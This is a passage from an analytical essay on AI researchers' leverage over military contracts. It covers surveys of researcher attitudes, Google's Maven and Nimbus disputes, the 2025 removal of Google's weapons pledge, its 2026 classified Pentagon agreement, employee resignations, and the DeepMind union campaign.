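| RAND, as reported by CSET | 2021 | 1,178 | 1.1% | Most were comfortable with many military uses, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised |

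The results conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents to judge another organisation's decision, while Aiken and colleagues asked respondents how they would feel about doing military work themselves. Someone could approve of Google's exit from a drone programme and still be happy to work on military logistics. Of Zhang's respondents, 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but 20 per cent strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 per cent strongly opposed work on logistics.

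Aiken and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked each person about one of several hypothetical contracts. Of those offered a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86 per cent were willing to work on it. Only 42 per cent were willing to build augmented-reality headsets for US soldiers, a project much like IVAS, but that figure comes from a small sample, eight of 19 people.

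The response rates are a bigger worry. Nearly 99 per cent of the people RAND contacted did not answer, and those who did may differ from the rest in unknown ways. The published figures are also inconsistent, since CSET's later comparison lists 164 responses and a 1.4 per cent response rate for its own survey. Zhang and colleagues had a higher response rate, but academics were more likely to answer than people in industry, and the sample was international.

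With those cautions, the protesters probably spoke for most AI researchers on autonomous weapons and perhaps on Maven, but not on military work in general. Surveys are a less reliable guide to what researchers would do. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31 per cent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Maven was a different kind of project, but only about a dozen people left Google over it, a far smaller share.

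The Pentagon needed only enough capable people at companies that would take the contract, not most of the profession, and even Aiken's small sample suggests such people were not rare. All three surveys predate the full-scale war in Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what engineers think now.

### What refusing can still achieve

Defenders of the protests can accept most of this history and still object to the conclusion, because a delay or a higher cost is an effect. Cukor lost his first-choice supplier, had to court a reluctant replacement and waited six months for a pilot. People who thought Maven harmful would count that as a gain, though the LinkedIn post described it as a loss. The delay to the display was probably closer to months than years, and some of it might have happened anyway, because Google would also have needed time to build one. There is no comparable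 figure for the delay to the algorithms.

The protests also drew attention to what Maven was for. In 2018, people involved said publicly that it had nothing to do with targeting. Manson told Hendrix that she could trace "quite robustly" that targeting had been the intention, and she called the campaigners' concerns "well-founded". Not long after the controversy, according to Kraus, the programme became exempt from reporters' requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Whether or not the protests prompted the exemption, the public learned little more about Maven for years.

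Another reply is that refusing military work can be right even if it changes nothing. The employees' letter said that "Google should not be in the business of war", a demand about Google rather than the Pentagon. One respondent to the survey by Aiken and colleagues described much of the Defense Department's work as "basically pointless murder" and would not take part "under any circumstances".

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He objects to such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. In Google's case, Palantir fits the role of that replacement rather well. Judged by consequences alone, George should apparently take the job, but Williams thought this reasoning left out people's special responsibility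 for what they themselves do.

Treating replaceability as an excuse is also a problem, because if Google and Microsoft may each build something on the grounds that the other otherwise would, neither is responsible for the result. Supporters of military work respond by appealing to democracy, as Nadella did at Microsoft. Poulson quotes Michael Brown, then head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, as saying in 2019 that the place to raise concerns about weapons was "at the ballot box". But an engineer who votes against a weapon is not obliged to build it if the vote is lost.

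These moral arguments do not show that the protests influenced policy, because an engineer can be right to refuse without affecting what the military buys. Refusals affect what it buys only if enough suppliers refuse at once, or if the military cannot do without a supplier that refuses. Google was the company Cukor wanted most, but he managed without it.

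## The view that workers' leverage has faded

In 2018 Google gave up its Maven contract after about 4,000 employees signed a letter and a dozen or so resigned. In April 2026 nearly 600 signed a letter asking the company to keep its AI off the Pentagon's classified networks, but Google signed the agreement with the Pentagon anyway. Current and former employees told the *Fortune* reporter Beatrice Nolan that staff have lost much of their leverage.

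Workers' leverage may have faded, but a protest can also fail because the employer now has more to lose by giving in, even if employees are as strong as ever. To tell which explanation is correct, we need to know what the employees' power depended on.

### Belfield's five factors

Belfield, who described employees as veto players, also analysed them as workers bargaining with management. In this analysis, their leverage depends partly on how well they can withstand the harm a dispute does to them. In 2020, he considered five factors from research on labour bargaining and judged that all except the structure of bargaining favoured AI workers.

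| Factor | What Belfield expected | The position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Google would stay sensitive to public opinion because it sells to consumers | Google still depends on consumers, but it also sells far more to the military |
| The structure of bargaining | Weak unions and non-disclosure agreements would keep favouring employers | Google recognises no union for its US staff, and its UK AI staff are seeking one |
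| Reliance on scarce skills | Staff would stay hard to replace, unless the work shifted from research to implementation | A few leading researchers are very hard to replace |
| The job market | The supply of trained people would grow, but demand might grow as fast | Layoffs have weakened most staff, while rivals compete for the best |
| Commitment to collective action | Unclear, because newcomers might not share the older culture | Fewer people sign letters than in 2018, but some still resign or organise |

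Most of these expectations were cautious and have held up fairly well. Belfield's main mistake was to treat AI workers as a single group, because their prospects have since diverged. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told *Fortune* that cost-cutting and layoffs have weakened tech workers, and that companies think AI may even replace engineers. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, said automation had made it harder to resist in the way that ended the Maven contract.

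The best-known researchers are in a much stronger position. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported in August that several of them, including a co-lead of Google's Gemini models, had left for competing laboratories, and that the next Gemini model was months late. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who opposed the Pentagon agreement, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that Google would not have cared if 100 random research engineers had quit, but that ten hard-to-replace people might have been enough.

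### Project Nimbus and the 2024 firings

Since Google and Amazon signed the Nimbus contract in May 2021, hundreds of their employees have signed letters or joined demonstrations against it, alleging that the technology supports Israel's military occupation. The companies have maintained that the contract is not meant for military work, but Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, describes it as supplying AI tools to Israel's military and top weapons manufacturers.

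On 16 April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more the following week, for a total of about 50 according to the campaign group No Tech for Apartheid. Google said that protesters had physically impeded colleagues and kept them out of its offices. Some of the fired workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law. They said the company had retaliated against them for lawful protest.

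The firings surely made protest look riskier, but Google might not have tolerated the same tactics in 2018 either. The Maven protesters had mostly signed letters and asked awkward questions at meetings, and an employer can much more easily justify firing people who occupy an office. Dissent also continued after the firings. In May 2024 around 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter against military contracts, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*. They were roughly 5 per cent of the division, which is about the same as the share of Google staff who had signed the Maven letter.

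Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes, including Maven and Nimbus. They classify Maven as a case in which Google abandoned the contested system and changed its institutional rules within a year, and Nimbus as unresolved after more than five years. They record Google as avoiding scrutiny in both cases. They also record it as defending the technology in the Maven case and restricting how anyone could challenge the technology in the Nimbus case.

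According to Pi and colleagues, the Nimbus contract prevents Google and Amazon from halting services because of boycott pressure or denying them to particular government bodies. Google could let its 18-month Maven contract lapse, but leaving Nimbus early would mean breaking a contract with a government. Google accepted these terms in 2021, before the industry's large layoffs, so a weak job market cannot fully explain why the campaign failed.

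Some of Pi and colleagues' coding is open to question. They count the AI Principles as part of the lasting institutional change after Maven, although Google has since removed the pledges that mattered most to the protesters. They also group Nimbus with disputes over anticipated harms. That fits 2021 better than 2024, when Israel was at war in Gaza and the harder problem was tracing particular harms to Google's services.

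Google also made it harder for employees to find one another. Laura Nolan said that after Maven the company shut down many internal mailing lists and the internal social network, where an employee had first exposed the contract to colleagues. The DeepMind researcher told *Fortune* that in 2026 some staff did not know about the letter against the Pentagon agreement. Still, employees could organise, at least within DeepMind, which kept a discussion channel for current events. When Turner posted there in February 2026, more than 125 people reacted with a heart. He contacted them privately and, with friends' help, collected about 250 signatures for a petition in a day or two.

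### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its pledges not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement. It justified the change by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* (2026). Hassabis also argued that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail.

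Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner objects that Hassabis himself had announced the removal of specific prohibitions. Google now appears to ask whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner argues that this is not a principle, because a principle is supposed to stop you from talking yourself into something later. His criticism is fair. The 2018 pledges had plenty of gaps, but employees could cite them to argue that a contract broke the rules.

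The change was especially awkward for DeepMind. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that when Google bought the laboratory in 2014, the acquisition agreement specified that its technology would not be used for military or intelligence purposes. In 2018 DeepMind and several of its leaders also pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

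### What Google agreed to in 2026

The April 2026 agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", a weaker limit than it might seem. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that American agencies can lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance in practice.

Under the agreement, Google's technology "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons that people do not properly supervise, the two uses that worried employees most. But experts said this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Turner wrote when the terms became public that Google had also accepted that it cannot veto particular uses.

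Google also committed to changing its safety filters at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, interpreted this as a duty to remove any safeguard that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. He thought OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon contained at least some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not. However, OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses may weaken that guarantee.

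Even strict limits would have been hard to enforce. An air gap separates the classified networks from the public internet, so Google cannot see what the military asks its models or how it uses the answers. In 2018, nine engineers refused to build a similar separation for government customers. Eight years later, Google employees objected to military uses that the air gap would hide from the company.

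Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. A Google spokeswoman quoted in an article on traeai said the company still believed that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to *Fortune* conceded that current language models are too large and slow to run on something like a drone. He worried more about the precedent, because more capable models might later reach the military on the same terms.

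### The campaign against the agreement

The employees' letter reached Pichai on 27 April. More than 20 directors and vice presidents had signed it, The Next Web reports, and about a third of all signatories asked to remain anonymous because they feared retaliation. The signatories wanted Google to refuse all classified work. They also asked it to disclose its existing Pentagon contracts and set up an ethics board that included employees, according to Quartz (2026).

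News of the signed agreement broke the same day. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11.45 that night. The letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, but many came too late to affect the decision. In 2018 the protesters learned of Maven about three months before Greene's announcement, and the contract they opposed was due to expire anyway.

Turner had started earlier. He believed executives had learned to withstand petitions and sit-ins, so he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. The petition with 250 signatures urged Dean to intervene. Turner then wrote 25 pages of proposed contract language. A review body would advise on government contracts, and Google would have to tell its AI staff whenever it overruled that body. He had lunch with Dean on 17 March and sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis referred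 him to two senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment.

Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that such a threat would have won at least some binding terms. This is a guess, since Google might have refused his demands anyway. We therefore can't tell from Turner's plan whether a star researcher could have stopped the agreement. Dean left in August to found a company with three colleagues, but no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon.

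Turner left on 9 June. René Mayrhofer, a director working on Android security, resigned around the same time, telling colleagues that he was a pacifist and that nobody inside the company was debating the agreement (quoted in Business Today, 2026). In October two more DeepMind employees left. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to control or veto the Pentagon's use of its AI, and to know little about how the military deployed it. Sofia Liguori, an engineer, told the BBC that she was in principle barred from criticising Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues feared for their careers if they spoke up. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) relays both interviews and Google's reply that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

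Liguori had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. Biddle reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced the agreement, using sick leave and holiday. These people gave up desirable jobs, so the commitment Belfield thought important had not disappeared. But they left one at a time over several months, mostly after the decision, which Google could handle more easily than a group threatening to leave beforehand. Turner had worried that Google could also break up a group of senior staff by offering a few of them large retention bonuses.

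### Government pressure and competition

Google also had strong reasons to sign that were unrelated to how much leverage its employees had. In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms, according to Turner. Anthropic, a competing AI company, refused to drop its contract's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. It argued that companies should not dictate how the military uses their technology in wartime.

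Anthropic sued, and a judge later called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". But Google's executives could see that refusing might lose them much more than one contract, and that other companies would accept. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed within hours of the action against Anthropic, and that on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, that had made agreements covering classified networks.

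Belfield's five factors do not include a customer's power to punish a company for agreeing with its own employees, or the value of the business at stake. Google's first Maven contract was worth about $15 million. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group alone, according to The Next Web. Even with the same leverage they had in 2018, employees would have found this decision much harder to reverse.

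Government pressure is only part of the explanation, because Google had been returning to military work for years. It won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022 and dropped its weapons pledge almost a year before the January ultimatum. By December 2025 Gemini was powering a Pentagon platform open to all defence personnel. Google had already decided it wanted the work, although the ultimatum may have determined the terms it accepted in 2026.

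The Pentagon's terms were not entirely fixed. OpenAI's agreement with it set off customer boycotts, staff dissent and at least one senior resignation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Belfield was right that companies selling to the public are vulnerable to bad publicity. Google's agreement attracted less attention than OpenAI's, and Google never announced it internally, so its employees had less public anger to draw on.

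### Where objections still carried weight

The 2018 protests were still affecting Google's business eight years later. In March 2026 *The New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after staff objected. Dean and other Google employees had just signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which added to those doubts. Turner, who had encouraged Dean to sign, thinks the brief made the Pentagon more hesitant. It may equally have encouraged Google to prove its reliability by accepting weaker limits.

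Google did stop bidding for one drone contract. Turner takes this as evidence that the company's ethics review can still block some projects, but he does not say that employee protest was the cause. If the review was responsible, part of the system Google set up after Maven has outlasted the pledges. However, reviewers can only assess uses they know about, and Google may never learn how its technology is used under the classified agreement.

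Microsoft made a clearer concession in September 2025, when it cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. *The Guardian* had reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Employees had been campaigning against the company's Israeli contracts, and Microsoft had fired several of them, including some who had occupied its president's office. The timing suggests that the newspaper's evidence mattered more than the sit-in, much as outside research had mattered more than the employees' letter with Amazon's Rekognition. Microsoft kept most of its work for Israel. It could act against this unit because its terms of service prohibited mass surveillance of civilians.

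DeepMind employees are trying to change the structure of bargaining, which Belfield thought was the factor least favourable to them. On 5 May 2026 UK staff asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that theirs would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory. In an internal CWU vote, 98 per cent were in favour, according to the news site particlenews.pages.dev. People who had already joined a union were likely to vote that way, so the result is little evidence of what other employees think.

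Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks. The talks did not satisfy the unions, and on 12 November they asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. A CWU official complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Meanwhile, a new law has given British unions a right to enter workplaces. As a result, Google will let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices, according to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026).

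By 1 December the organisers were preparing for a vote covering about 1,200 London staff. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that they want a collective agreement that lets employees refuse work on ethical grounds, particularly on technology for automated killing or surveillance. Winning the vote would not be enough to secure this, because compulsory recognition in Britain normally obliges an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Google could still decline to discuss military contracts. Organisers have also suggested "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on Google's core AI products.
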